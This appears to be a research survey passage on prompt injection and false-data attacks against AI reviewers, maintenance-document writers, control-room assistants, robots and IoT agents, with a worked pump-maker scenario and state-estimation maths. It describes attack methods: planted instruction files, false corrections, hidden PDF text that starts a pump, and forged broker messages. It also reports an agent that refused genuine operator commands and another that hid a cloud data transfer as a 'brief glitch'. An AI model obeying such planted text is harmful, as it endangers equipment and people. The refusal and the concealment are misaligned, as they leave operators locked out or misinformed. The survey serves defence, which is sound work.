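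Removing Markdown files stopped every instruction-file attack, because all three instruction files use that format, but it also hides real documentation from the reviewer. Two attacks still worked with all three inexpensive measures in place. One was the long description that increases the bill. The other, which worked on GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models, was a false audit notice in the description with an instruction to approve the change.

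Refusing outsiders was the only single measure that stopped all nine attacks, because all nine came from outsiders. On these tests, it did as well as all the measures combined and lost one fewer task. The other measures would still help if the attacker had a trusted account, which the tests didn't include. An open-source project that relies on strangers' contributions would lose most of the benefit of automatic review by refusing outsiders, while a manufacturer with a private firmware repository would lose very little.

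A project can also require a person to approve each run before it starts. Refusing a run stops any attack in it, but once the person approves, the agent is as exposed as before. Removing the agent's permission to merge changes prevents automatic merges, but its review can still be wrong or reveal a credential. A person making the final decision could notice the added instruction file if they read the list of changes instead of relying on the review.

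Five tasks and nine attacks are too few to compare the measures precisely, because a single task changes the score by 20 percentage points. The researchers also warn that they tested only Markdown. Google's agent can load commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written as programs. Vendors keep adding such features, so a project that maintains its own list of dangerous files will always risk missing new ones.

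### Which version of the file the harness loads

The harness could load instructions only from the base branch, the version of the project that its owners have already accepted. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, Anthropic's action used to load a tool configuration file from the pull request, which let an attacker run a program on the build machine. Since version 1.0.74, the action has replaced that file with the copy from the base branch before Claude starts.

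By April 2026, the action did the same for a CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder. The developer mahangu pointed out in *fix* (2026), a proposed change to the action, that Claude Code also loads such files from subfolders, and that the action didn't replace those. GitInject's attacks on Claude may therefore work on some versions of the action and fail on others, depending on where the attacker puts the file. Isbarov and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors before publication and acknowledge that any of the results may have changed since.

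Anthropic's *Security* page for the action warns against copying an untrusted branch into the main working folder. It recommends putting the accepted version there and the proposed version in a subfolder. If mahangu is right about subfolders, an instruction file in the proposed version might still load. The page also notes that a simpler version of the action, which some developers build on, doesn't replace configuration files.

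In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its AI reviewer, Copilot, would read instruction files from the branch with the proposed changes instead of the base branch. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them. Copilot also reads the instruction files meant for Anthropic's and Google's agents. The same update put Copilot behind a firewall by default, which should make it harder to send out a stolen credential but can't stop Copilot from following an instruction to overlook a flaw.

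GitInject didn't test Copilot, so how readily it follows such a file is unknown. The default settings limit the damage because, according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot leaves its review as a comment, which doesn't count towards the approvals a change needs. Owners can let it approve changes, but those who do should have a person check every edit to an instruction file.

### Reviewers in firmware projects

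None of GitInject's tests involved firmware, but firmware developers use the same platforms and agents. TinyUSB, open-source software that lets small devices communicate over USB, uses Anthropic's action. According to a copy of its workflow file hosted by Pigweed, Google's embedded software project, TinyUSB uses two of the countermeasures. Only its owners, members and collaborators can call Claude, and Claude has no shell. The developers explain in the file that building a stranger's code means running it, so "no command allowlist can safely contain it". Claude can still edit files, and a separate service builds and tests the result.

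TinyUSB's rule checks who calls Claude, but a maintainer can call it to review a stranger's pull request. The stranger's code and description then reach an agent that can write to the repository. It would be much harder for Claude to steal a credential without a shell, but a misleading comment about a timing limit could still affect its advice.

The thefts should work much the same way in a firmware project, since they happen on the build machine before any device is involved. The results on corrupted judgment are harder to apply to firmware. In GitInject, Claude found the flaw when nobody interfered, because the mistake is well known and visible in the code. Whether a motor can safely run dry for ten seconds depends on the motor, and the answer may appear only in a supplier's data sheet or an engineer's test results. A reviewer without that information could approve a dangerous limit even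 with no attacker. If the reviewer gets it from a data sheet in the repository, anyone who can edit the data sheet can influence the review.

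## Injected text in maintenance orders and compliance documents

Companies also use language models to turn data sheets, sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders and compliance documents, which people act on without code review. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026), Watson, Bücheler and Richards of Purdue University planted text in the source material for such documents. The attacks succeeded in 65.1 per cent of 3,000 trials, and false corrections worked better than any other kind of planted text.

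Models already do some of this work on real equipment data. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) describe an IBM Research agent, developed with records from 11 chillers, that recommends work orders from alerts, sensor anomalies and past orders. Many of the old orders were uncategorised notes full of jargon, so they used language models to draw up 137 standard codes for labelling them. They studied how useful the agent was but did not test attacks on it.

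### Six documents and five kinds of attack

The Purdue team had five models write six kinds of document: maintenance work orders, inspection reports, summaries of chemical hazards, procurement records, product descriptions in a standard industrial format, and digital product passports, the product life-cycle records that the EU is introducing. The planted text had one of five aims.

| Type | Aim of the planted text | Possible result at the pump maker |
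|---|---|---|
| Override | Replace the model's instructions | The work order reports no fault, whatever the log contains |
| Exfiltration | Put confidential information in the output | A contractor's work order includes an internal reference number |
| Schema break | Change the required format | The order gains a field that the maintenance system can't read |
| Suppression | Leave something out | An inspection report omits a failed test |
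| Falsification | Replace a true value with a false one | The order gives the wrong bearing temperature |

The team either hid the text in the source document or added it to the prompt. Hidden text succeeded in 57.0 per cent of trials and added text in 73.2 per cent, perhaps because added text sits closer to the point where the model starts writing. The lower figure is the relevant one for an outsider who can only write into a log or data sheet. Adding text to the prompt requires access to the request, and a model has little basis for rejecting what arrives there. But text from a log could gain the same advantage once one model's diagnosis becomes part of the next model's request.

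The overall success rate depends heavily on which models the team chose, since the models' averages ranged from 10.7 to 89.7 per cent. Three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most types of attack succeeded against them more than 83 per cent of the time. Against GPT-4o, overrides succeeded in 30 per cent of trials, exfiltration in 40 per cent, schema breaks in 46 per cent and falsification in all of them. Claude Sonnet was the most robust, but falsification succeeded in 45 per cent of its trials. If the trials were divided evenly among the attack types, the other attacks on Claude succeeded about 2 per cent of the time overall.

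In the predictive-maintenance task, which produces the work orders, falsification succeeded in 97 per cent of trials. This is an average over five models, so even if falsification succeeded every time against the other four, it must have succeeded in about 85 per cent of Claude's trials. Claude's result in this task, the closest to the pump maker's, is therefore much worse than its 45 per cent average. Suppression showed the opposite pattern, succeeding in only 27 per cent of predictive-maintenance trials but 78 per cent of quality-control trials. Watson and colleagues suggest that missing information is more noticeable in some documents than in others.

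### Why a false correction is hard to refuse

A language model can reject a command in a data sheet without knowing whether the command's content is true, because a data sheet should not contain orders for a model. False corrections are harder to detect because real corrections are a normal part of industrial documents. Sensors drift, installers mix up labels and suppliers revise specifications, so a model that ignored every correction would write wrong work orders. To recognise a false correction, the model needs other evidence of the true value. A false correction also fits the model's task, as AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses did, and Watson and colleagues point out that ordinary users often ask for such changes.

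*ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on personal AI agents, compared how Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled different alerts on web pages with the same design and the same kind of data. When an alert contained an instruction to update a record, Claude checked it against other sources and refused. It didn't check an alert that only reported a mismatched value, and copied the false finding into a report for a senior manager. The comparison covers only three cases, too few to estimate a success rate. But an agent investigating an incident is supposed to report discrepancies, which makes a false one hard to tell from a useful finding.

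The choice of false value also affects how easily an injection is detected. In one Purdue procurement trial, Claude read a planted instruction to change a quoted price to $0.01. It kept the real total of $11,040 and reported a suspected prompt injection. Both the instruction and the absurd price were warning signs. A note saying that the supplier had revised the quotation to $11,400 would have contained no instruction and a plausible price.

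### A false bearing temperature becomes a work order

Suppose the pump maker's model writes work orders from a sensor log that includes a field for remarks. *Why Anti-Friction Bearings Are Heating Up* (2016), by the pump manufacturer GIW, gives 60 to 68 °C as the normal running temperature of a rolling bearing and 82 °C as the usual alarm point, and advises operators to shut the pump down at 88 °C. A bearing reaches 84 °C and sets off the alarm. An attacker has written in the remarks that the sensor has read 20 degrees too high since it was replaced, and that the true temperature is 64 °C.

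1. The model accepts the remark as calibration information and enters 64 °C in the work order.
2. Because 64 °C is normal, it gives the order routine priority, blames the sensor and asks a technician to subtract 20 degrees from its readings in the controller.
3. The maintenance system checks the order's format. The temperature is a number, the priority comes from the permitted list and no field is missing, so the order passes.
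4. The technician enters the correction. The controller now sounds the alarm only when the bearing is really at 102 °C, and stops the pump at 108 °C.
5. The completed order enters the maintenance history, where the next model finds what looks like confirmation that the sensor was faulty.

The Purdue trials provide evidence only for the start of this sequence, where the false value enters the document. Until the fourth step, the pump's own shutdown limit still works, because the controller uses the uncorrected reading. (An attacker who could falsify the reading itself wouldn't need a remark.)

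The technician can stop the attack by measuring the temperature before changing anything. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, suggest that staff check an AI system's output with alternative sensors, such as human senses, in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025). Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes. The technician can't check this bearing by touch, because a healthy bearing is already hotter than about 54 °C, the temperature at which GIW warns that skin starts to hurt. The check requires an infrared thermometer or a similar instrument.

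CISA and ASD's ACSC also state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They want a model's recommendations to go through the operator's existing procedure for approving changes. At the pump maker, that procedure would have to cover sensor corrections, because a routine calibration order can raise the actual shutdown temperature by 20 degrees even if the limit appears nowhere in the order.

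### A valid form with false contents

A schema lists the fields a document must or may contain and the type of value each one accepts. The Purdue schema prohibited extra fields, and Watson and colleagues think this made schema breaks less effective. Their figures don't support this very well, since schema breaks succeeded in 61 per cent of trials with hidden text and 71 per cent with added text, close to the averages for all attacks. The prohibition would be more useful if ordinary code enforced it by rejecting any document with an extra field, because a model can ignore the rule.

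Even strict enforcement of the schema wouldn't stop falsification, since 64 and 84 are both valid numbers. A permitted range would catch a bearing temperature of 640 °C, but an attacker who wants the bearing to look healthy will choose a normal value.

Models also produce wrong values in a valid format when nobody is attacking them. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, which almost always followed the schema. The best scores for exact matches were 83.0 per cent on ordinary text, 67.2 per cent on text from scanned documents and other page images, and 23.7 per cent on long meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the expected answer was "American". In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), people checked 100 records that a model had extracted in a valid format and changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7 per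 cent).

### Problems with the Purdue figures

The Purdue team scored the attacks by searching each output for marker text that a successful attack would leave. This makes it practical to score 3,000 documents, but it can count a warning as a success. In one trial, Claude noticed a planted section with a confidential reference number and recommended a check for tampering, but leaked the number by repeating it in the warning. Falsification is harder to score. A model might helpfully warn a technician that a remark gives 64 °C while the sensor shows 84 °C, yet a search for the false value would still find it. Some of Claude's falsification failures may be warnings of this kind, though it's harder to explain GPT-4o's 100 per cent failure rate that way.

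The team also produced 150 documents without an attack but did not measure whether they were correct. This is a particular problem for suppression, because a model that often leaves out failed tests even without an attack would appear to be following the attacker's instructions.

Such documents can be faulty even without an attack. In an earlier study, *From Regulation to Implementation*, the same three researchers (Bücheler, Watson and Richards, 2026) had five models write 400 battery passports. The passports included nearly all the required information, but only 82.2 per cent were valid JSON, a common data format, and 63.2 per cent matched the schema. Only 3.2 per cent passed a full validator, which also checks whether the parts of the document are consistent with each other. Longer instructions didn't reliably help. When the prompt added only the text of the regulation, 98 per cent of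 the passports matched the schema, compared with 5 per cent for the most detailed prompt. A company that applied the full validator would have to repair almost every document, so its staff might get used to overriding the check.

All the documents in the attack study were synthetic. Real maintenance logs are often longer and less tidy, which could lower the success rate by hiding the planted text from the model, or raise it by making the text look more natural.

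The paper also has two inconsistencies. It reports three variants of each payload, which with five documents per task would give 4,500 attacked outputs, but the reported total of 3,000 matches two variants. It also calls the most robust model "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" in the list of models but "Claude Sonnet 5" in the results. Bücheler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, so that version is somewhat more likely, but the 45 per cent figure can't be assigned to either generation until the team clears this up.

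### When several sources share one origin

Watson and colleagues recommend that companies compare several sources before a value enters a document. At the pump maker, a vibration sensor might show that the bearing described as healthy in the remark is wearing out. The comparison fails if the sources share an origin. The work order, the fault diagnosis and the maintenance history might all list 64 °C because a model copied that value from the same remark.

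Asking a model the same question several times has this weakness too. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested the method on Mistral-7B, a small model, using 60 questions about company filings. With correct evidence, the five answers to a question agreed 55 per cent of the time, and the majority answer was right for half of the questions. With a wrong figure planted in a plausible passage, the answers agreed 59 per cent of the time and the majority was never right. A check that used the same passage caught 35 per cent of the wrong answers, while a check against an independent source caught 77 per cent. The 77 per cent is a best case, because the researchers supplied a source they knew to be correct.

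Models can also treat copies of a claim as independent confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models with false news reports about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6 per cent of the false claims after one report and 71 per cent after three identical copies from different outlets. For phi4, another small model, the rate rose from 21 to 90 per cent. A note explaining that the copies came from one source made little difference to these two models, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 76 per cent to zero.

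The note worked less well when the three reports were worded differently, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36 per cent of the claims. The pump maker's situation is closer to this case, because a model writes each diagnosis and work order in new words. Software that looks for similar text won't reliably find these reworded copies either. The detector that Metales and colleagues used recognised none of the 600 news articles that three models had rewritten.

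A second model that reads the same log isn't an independent source either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about agents that share a model family, a document collection or an earlier tool. The harness would have to record where each value first came from and count all the documents that repeat it as one source. *Data Fusion* (2015), a work on conflicting databases, explains that sources that share many false values have probably copied from each other, whereas accurate sources agree even without copying. Once a technician finds that 64 °C is wrong, the pump maker can search for other documents with the same error to see how far it has spread.

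Whether a source is independent depends on who might be lying. A reading from a handheld thermometer is independent of the pump's log. To check whether someone altered a supplier's data sheet on its way, the pump maker could download a second copy directly from the supplier and compare the two. If the supplier itself had published a false rating, both copies would contain it, so the maker would have to test the part or pay a laboratory to do it.

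## Hostile text in device messages, sensor labels and control-room tools

A technician can still catch a false work order before carrying it out. Other tools put a model closer to the machine by having it explain readings to an operator, write values to a control system or direct a robot. Researchers have often misled such tools with planted text, but most of the equipment was simulated. The attack that came closest to a full chain from device text to physical action operated real home appliances, but its text came from a calendar invitation. Nobody appears to have published a test that starts with text from a device and ends with new firmware on one.

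### A sensor label and the operator's explanation

Raval and colleagues simulated a control system in which a numerical program tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation to match. At every step, a language model writes one sentence telling the operator why the program acted as it did. Each reading arrives with a text label that names its source, and the attacker controls only this label. He could do so by breaking into a system that passes readings on, or by registering a data source of his own.

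The team put five standard kinds of injection into the label and tried them on three models.

| Planted text | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for values from the prompt | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Direct override | Failed | Worked | Worked |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | Failed | Failed | Worked |
| Role-play | Failed | Failed | Worked |
| Fake structured data | Failed | Failed | Failed |

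Readers can't calculate success rates from these results. The paper defines success as working in a majority of attempts, but elsewhere reports one trial for each combination. A chart of the same experiment lists partly different attacks and contradicts some of the results. Raval and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy but have not resolved it. The experiment suggests that a label can change what a model writes, but it can't show which model is safest.

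The attack that worked on all three models revealed details such as the assumed capacity of the grid, which helps only an attacker who can read the explanations. The label never reaches the program that sets generation, so any physical effect depends on what the operator does after reading the explanation. At the pump maker, a site name that made the model describe a failing bearing as normal would do more harm than leaking such details.

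Raval and colleagues propose several defences but tested none. One is to accept only labels from a fixed list and limit their length. The pump maker could do something similar by giving the model a site number instead of the name the installer typed.

The explanations were a poor safeguard even without a hostile label. The team gave each model 20 cases in which the program had changed generation in the wrong direction although its own planner rated a better option higher. GPT-4o and Claude each justified 16 of these actions, and Gemini justified 19. The prompt asked why the program had chosen the action, so the models were partly following instructions. An operator who wants to be warned of bad actions should at least ask the model whether the action was right.

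### A pump in a mock control room

In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (July 2025), the blogger veganmosfet connected Claude Sonnet 4 to a mock-up of WinCC, Siemens software for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. An open-source add-on let Claude read and write control values. The user asked Claude to summarise a PDF attached to an email. The PDF looked like an ordinary request for a pay rise but also contained an encoded instruction in small white type on a white background. Claude summarised the request and then switched on a pump.

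No confirmation appeared because the engineer in the scenario had tired of such prompts and chosen to always accept them. The add-on had no bug; it was built to let a model write control values. The blog post describes damaged machines, but only as part of the story around the demonstration. It reports one success and gives no count of failed attempts.

A follow-up in November, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, tested six models on a new mock-up, with hostile text hidden in a web page. All six switched on the pump, although the tool's description included a warning that it controlled real industrial equipment. One text worked on all four open models, which had 4 to 230 billion parameters. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a different text, and GPT-5 took more effort. The harness had no permission checks. Like Tenet's attack on Claude Code, this test shows what an attacker can achieve by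 practising on a model, but it doesn't show how often a first attempt would work.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) measured attack success rates on two small open models in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. One of the models' 12 tools could change an actuator's setpoint, the value that a controller tries to maintain. Each model was tested in 156 attack episodes. The model with 1.5 billion parameters proposed the attacker's action in 64 per cent of them, and the model with 7 billion did so in 84 per cent. These figures also include attacks on email, files and databases, so the rate for setpoints alone may differ. A program outside the models blocked most of the proposals.

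In at least one real control-room assistant, the model has much less power than in these mock-ups. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a GE Vernova system that helps operators at two gas power plants trace the logic behind the controls. An earlier version let a model plan its own searches. In the deployed version, fixed software does the searching, and the model only explains the evidence and interprets some of the users' questions. On 40 test questions, fixed search plans used a twentieth of the tokens and a third of the time that model-planned searches did.

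Neither of the model's remaining jobs involves operating the plant. Hostile text in the plant's documents could still distort an explanation, and Fu and Gabriel warn that wrongly explaining a cause can mislead the response to an incident. The mock-ups therefore show what could happen if a plant gave a model write access, but they aren't evidence that plants commonly do so.

### A simulated nuclear plant

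The mock control-room experiments ended when a value changed. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also simulated the consequences for the plant. Five agents, all running the same model, operated a simplified nuclear plant. Attackers posed as regulators, managers or suppliers and sent up to ten messages in a session. An attack succeeded only if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, so no model had to judge whether a reply sounded dangerous.

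The team replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models, and between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent succeeded against each model. A third of the sessions succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four. A company therefore can't assume an attack that fails on one model will fail on another, even if the two models have similar average scores.

The recorded attackers couldn't react to the new models' replies. In a larger test with fresh attacks, the attacker received feedback after every message. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7 per cent of these sessions, compared with 11.4 per cent in the replay, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent. The two sets of sessions differ in other ways, but the gap again suggests that fixed tests understate the danger from an attacker who adapts.

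These attackers could talk with the operators, unlike someone who can only write a pump's site name. The nuclear plant is also a text-based simulation with simple rules, so the results are about how agents respond to pressure and provide little information about reactor physics.

### Robots that read a notice

A robot may also receive hostile text from its surroundings, such as a printed notice on a kitchen counter. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested this in *When Prompts Control Robots*, using a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini planned the robots' actions. Their robot software couldn't read signs, so they added the text directly to its list of observations. They call their success rates upper bounds because a real camera would misread some notices. Those bounds apply only to the wording they tested, however, and an attacker who refined the text against the same model might exceed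 them.

In the simplest attack, the text told a robot that was putting food in the fridge to break a mug and an egg. With a plain instruction, the robot carried out 20 per cent of these harmful actions. The rate rose to 50 per cent when the text was worded as a system override, and to 70 per cent when it was worded as a kitchen notice that the two objects were contaminated. Each figure comes from five runs with two possible harmful actions in each, so the differences are uncertain. Like AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses, the contamination notice gave the model a practical reason to act.

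Attacks that required more steps succeeded less often. For the three wordings that the team tried on both goals, the average success rate fell from 63 to 15 per cent when the robot had to complete four steps and shut a knife in a microwave. The same attacks succeeded more often when the text was in the task instruction. The module that plans the whole task reads that instruction, while only the module that chooses the next action reads the robot's observations. Watson and colleagues found a similar advantage for text added to the prompt.

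An attack could also spread from one robot to another, because one prompt held the observations of the whole team. The second robot performed a harmful action in all five runs when the hostile text was in the first robot's observations, but the first robot never did when the text was in the second robot's observations. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that the model chooses the first robot's action before it reaches the second robot's observations.

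In a later comparison, giving each robot a separate model call reduced the spread from three runs in five to none. The team then wrote a notice claiming that the egg was contaminating the food the second robot had to protect. The notice reached the second robot through shared memory, and in one run out of five the robot broke the egg after finishing its own work.

If a pump maker's harness puts records from many pumps into one prompt, text from one pump might affect the settings proposed for another. Making a separate call for each pump would reduce this risk but make it harder to find a fault that the pumps share.

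### Real devices that accept forged messages

In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) used real devices to study which weaknesses come from the way agents and devices communicate. They deliberately left prompt injection out of their tests. Their home automation system was in daily use and had three agents: Claude Opus 4.6 on a desktop computer, Gemini 3.1 Pro on an Android phone and GPT-5.2 on a small computer that controlled the devices. The devices included five lights, three switches, two motion sensors and a camera.

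The agents exchanged commands through MQTT, a messaging protocol common in connected devices. A sender publishes a message under a topic, and a central program called a broker passes it to every subscriber to that topic. When the agents behaved normally, all 100 commands the team checked listed the correct sender and time. But the agents filled in this information themselves, and the broker didn't verify it.

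The broker accepted every kind of forged or irregular message that the team tried:

- a command with no sender
- a command in another agent's name
- an old command sent again
- a command published directly to a safety topic, which bypassed the agents altogether

These weaknesses would remain even if the model resisted every prompt injection, because a device can carry out a forged command that never passed through a model. The attacker needs access to the broker, which in this system was reachable only through a private network. A stolen phone, leaked credentials or a malicious add-on for one of the agents might provide that access.

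In an unplanned result of the tests, the coordinating agent began to treat the whole channel as hostile after receiving several forged messages. It refused genuine commands from its operator, who had to confirm them through the messaging service Telegram. An attacker could exploit this caution to lock operators out. At a waterworks, refusing to start a standby pump may do as much harm as starting the wrong pump.

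Sensor data can also cause trouble just by being too large. When the team sent the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of readings, more than its local model could handle, the software passed the data to a cloud provider without telling the user, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch".

Zhan and colleagues recommend signed messages, replay protection and limits on who may publish to each topic. These are established techniques, but the team didn't test them. The results come from one home network, and a factory may already use some of these protections. A pump maker can check its own system fairly easily by sending a test pump a command under a false name.

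### From a calendar invitation to a real window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that planted text can lead to physical actions. They sent calendar invitations, emails and shared documents containing hostile instructions to their own accounts, then asked Google's Gemini assistants ordinary questions, such as which meetings were coming up. The planted text entered Gemini's prompt along with the information needed to answer. In some of the 14 attacks they demonstrated, Gemini then operated home appliances, including a window, a boiler and the lights.

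The attacker needed only the victim's email address, and the assistant was a commercial product with access to real equipment. This attack chain is more complete than any in the control-room or robot experiments. It still differs from the pump maker's case because the text came from a different source and Gemini sent a direct command instead of changing the device's software.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before the team published, Google added more confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and programs that detect injections. Nassi and colleagues estimate that the risk could fall from mostly high or critical to between very low and medium. The attacks therefore show how Gemini behaved in early 2025 and shouldn't count as evidence about its present version.

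### Damage, delay and interlocks

Nassi and colleagues rate an attack partly by how easily the victim can reverse it. Switching the lights back on takes a moment. An open window is also easy to close, but they rate opening one as more serious because a burglar may come in before anyone closes it.

Attacks caused permanent damage in one task of the kitchen experiment. The robot had to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge, but in 19 of 20 attacked runs it broke the mug before trying to put it away. In the five runs where its observations included a contamination notice, the robot then resumed the task and put away the plate and the bowl, but it could not finish because the mug was broken.

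Direct commands leave little time to react. In the home network, a light took an average of 117 milliseconds from the agent's command to confirmation that its state had changed. A person would almost certainly be too late to stop even a slower device, but Zhan and colleagues argue that a monitoring program could still intervene, because a door lock takes about half a second to move and a motorised valve takes one or two seconds. They didn't build such a monitor, and its stop command would take roughly another tenth of a second to arrive.

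Records can also arrive after the damage has occurred. When the team cut the phone's Wi-Fi, the phone took 35.7 seconds to reconnect through a USB cable, and nobody could monitor its agent or send it commands during that time. A phone that switched to a mobile network would probably reconnect sooner. An attacker who can disrupt the network could choose when this gap occurs.

Firmware takes days or weeks to reach a device, which gives the maker many more chances to notice a bad change. But the change remains after the attacker has gone, and it may do nothing until a certain condition arises, such as a dry well.

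An interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action under set conditions, may stop a dangerous command regardless of why the model sent it. For example, a thermal switch cuts the power to an overheating motor. A controller may accept a command that never has the intended effect, so *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that attack industrial controllers, tests whether access to a controller leads to sustained physical impact.

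The experiments give little evidence of how often an interlock would help. The mock control rooms had none. The kitchen simulator blocked one harmful attempt because the robot hadn't met a physical condition, such as holding the right object. For the nuclear plant, Lee and colleagues credit a lock in ordinary code with keeping the success rate of attacks on a pressure alarm below 15 per cent for two models. That explanation is doubtful, because the lock was off in half the configurations and another model, Gemma 4, lost a safety function in 7 of 18 replayed attacks of the same kind.

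An interlock also allows anything within its limits. Starting a pump is a normal command, and the harm in veganmosfet's scenario came from starting it at the wrong time. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) analysed a typical robot design in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* and found no independent check of a command's meaning between the user's request and the motors. A firmware release can also change any limit stored in the firmware, though a separate thermal switch would keep working.

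### The untested route into firmware

Researchers have tested most steps of the pump maker's loop, but in separate systems and usually without a physical device.

| Step | Closest test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text attached to a reading changes an explanation | Raval and colleagues | Reliable rates and any effect on the equipment |
| A stranger's log entry changes a diagnosis | Pasquini and colleagues | Physical devices |
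| Planted text changes a work order | *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Real maintenance records and a technician's response |
| A model repairs firmware | *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* | An attacker who plants text, and a release to devices |
| Text in a build log changes a release | Isbarov and colleagues | Firmware, and an attacker without write access |
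| Planted text operates real equipment | Nassi and colleagues | Text from a device, and any change to its software |
| A device installs an update that planted text has altered | None found | |

A search of research preprints found no study that follows a stranger's text from a device's message, through a model's diagnosis and repair, to firmware that a device installs. A manufacturer may have run such a test privately. The neighbouring fields are also new. *CARI* (2026) reviews earlier attacks on coding agents, most of which begin with development material such as issues, pull requests and tool descriptions. Watson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that no earlier literature directly discussed targeted injection into industrial documents.

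Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps would be the wrong way to estimate the risk, because one step can affect whether the next succeeds. A model that rewrites a log entry as a diagnosis might remove the attacker's instruction, which would make the next step fail. It might also add correct version numbers, as the agents did in the AIOpsDoom trials, making the next model more likely to accept the diagnosis. Only a test of the connected steps can show which effect is stronger.

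The pump maker could test this attack without endangering a customer. It would need a spare pump on a test bench, a copy of its build pipeline and a signing key that no pump in the field accepts. Testers would enter a false diagnosis in the username field of the maintenance page and let the usual agents work on the resulting fault. The attacker's goal could be replaced with a harmless change, such as a different blinking pattern for a status light. The testers should repeat the attack many times and record the step at which each attempt fails, because an attack stopped only when a reviewer happens to notice the odd change needs a different remedy from one that never gets past the diagnosis.

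## False readings and poisoned training data

A filter can search for planted instructions, but an attacker can also mislead an agent with material that contains none, such as plausible sensor readings, working code with an unusual pattern, or a truthful report of a rare repair.

### False readings that agree with each other

Power engineers knew about false readings long before anyone connected a language model to a grid. A control centre can't measure everything, and its meters are slightly inaccurate, so it uses a program to estimate the most likely state of the grid from all the readings together. This process is called state estimation. The program also checks how well the readings fit its estimate, because a broken meter usually disagrees with the others. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker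 who changes several readings together can shift the estimate without affecting this check.

The method assumes that z = Hx + e. Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of quantities the control centre wants to know, and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H gives the reading that each meter should show for any state x. The estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those that the estimate implies. If its norm (its overall size) exceeds a threshold, the program reports bad data.

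The attacker chooses an error c and adds a = Hc to the readings:

1. The new estimate is (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc). The part with z gives x̂ as before. In the other part, (HᵀWH)⁻¹ and HᵀWH cancel out and leave c, so the estimate becomes x̂ + c.
2. The new residual is z + Hc − H(x̂ + c). The two Hc terms cancel out, which leaves z − Hx̂, the old residual.

Meters that had not been tampered with would have shown the same readings if the true state had differed by c, so checking whether the readings disagree can't distinguish false readings from a real difference in the state.

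Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the flow in one pipe. The flow is the only unknown, H is a column of three ones, and the estimate is the average of the three readings.

| Readings (litres per second) | Estimate | Residual norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 13.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 11 | 2.45 |
| 13.0, 13.1, 12.9 | 13 | 0.14 |

A threshold of 0.5 would catch the attacker who raises one reading by 3 but miss the one who raises all three. The first attacker could still raise that one reading by almost 0.6, and the estimate by almost 0.2, before the norm reached 0.5. In a longer journal version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) analyse such attacks, which exploit the errors that the check tolerates.

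The attacker has to know H, which depends on how the grid's lines are connected and changes with repairs and faults. He also has to control the right meters. With m meters and n unknown quantities, any m − n + 1 meters are enough, which in the pipe example means all three. He may need only a small fraction of the meters in a large grid. In a simulated grid with 300 nodes, about 10 of the 1,122 meters were usually enough to put a chosen error into one quantity. Liu and colleagues nevertheless saw no immediate threat to real grids, because control centres guard information about the connections and many meters are in protected substations. Their proof also uses a linear approximation that becomes less accurate in large grids.

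The pump maker has less protection because a customer or thief can have physical access to the whole device. If all three flow sensors report through one controller, anyone with enough access to change one reading can change all three.

A measurement that the attacker can't change can expose the false readings. If the pump fills a tank, a flow of 13 litres per second instead of 10 should add 10.8 more cubic metres of water every hour. A level sensor with its own connection would show that this water never arrived. For power grids, Liu and colleagues cite work on the minimum number of meters an operator has to protect and on adding phasor measurement units, which make bad readings easier to detect.

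### A second measurement in a solar grid

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested how much an independent measurement helps when a program approves changes to a grid. In the simulation, 26 solar installations feed a local network, and their owners ask to supply more power. Too much power pushes the voltage above its limit. The program uses the estimated state of the grid to predict the effect of each request, and approves the request if the predicted voltage stays within the limit.

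The attacker controls the data that the solar installations send through cloud services. This access seems more plausible than a break-in at several substations. Xia cites a 2025 study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the equipment and cloud platforms of three major solar vendors.

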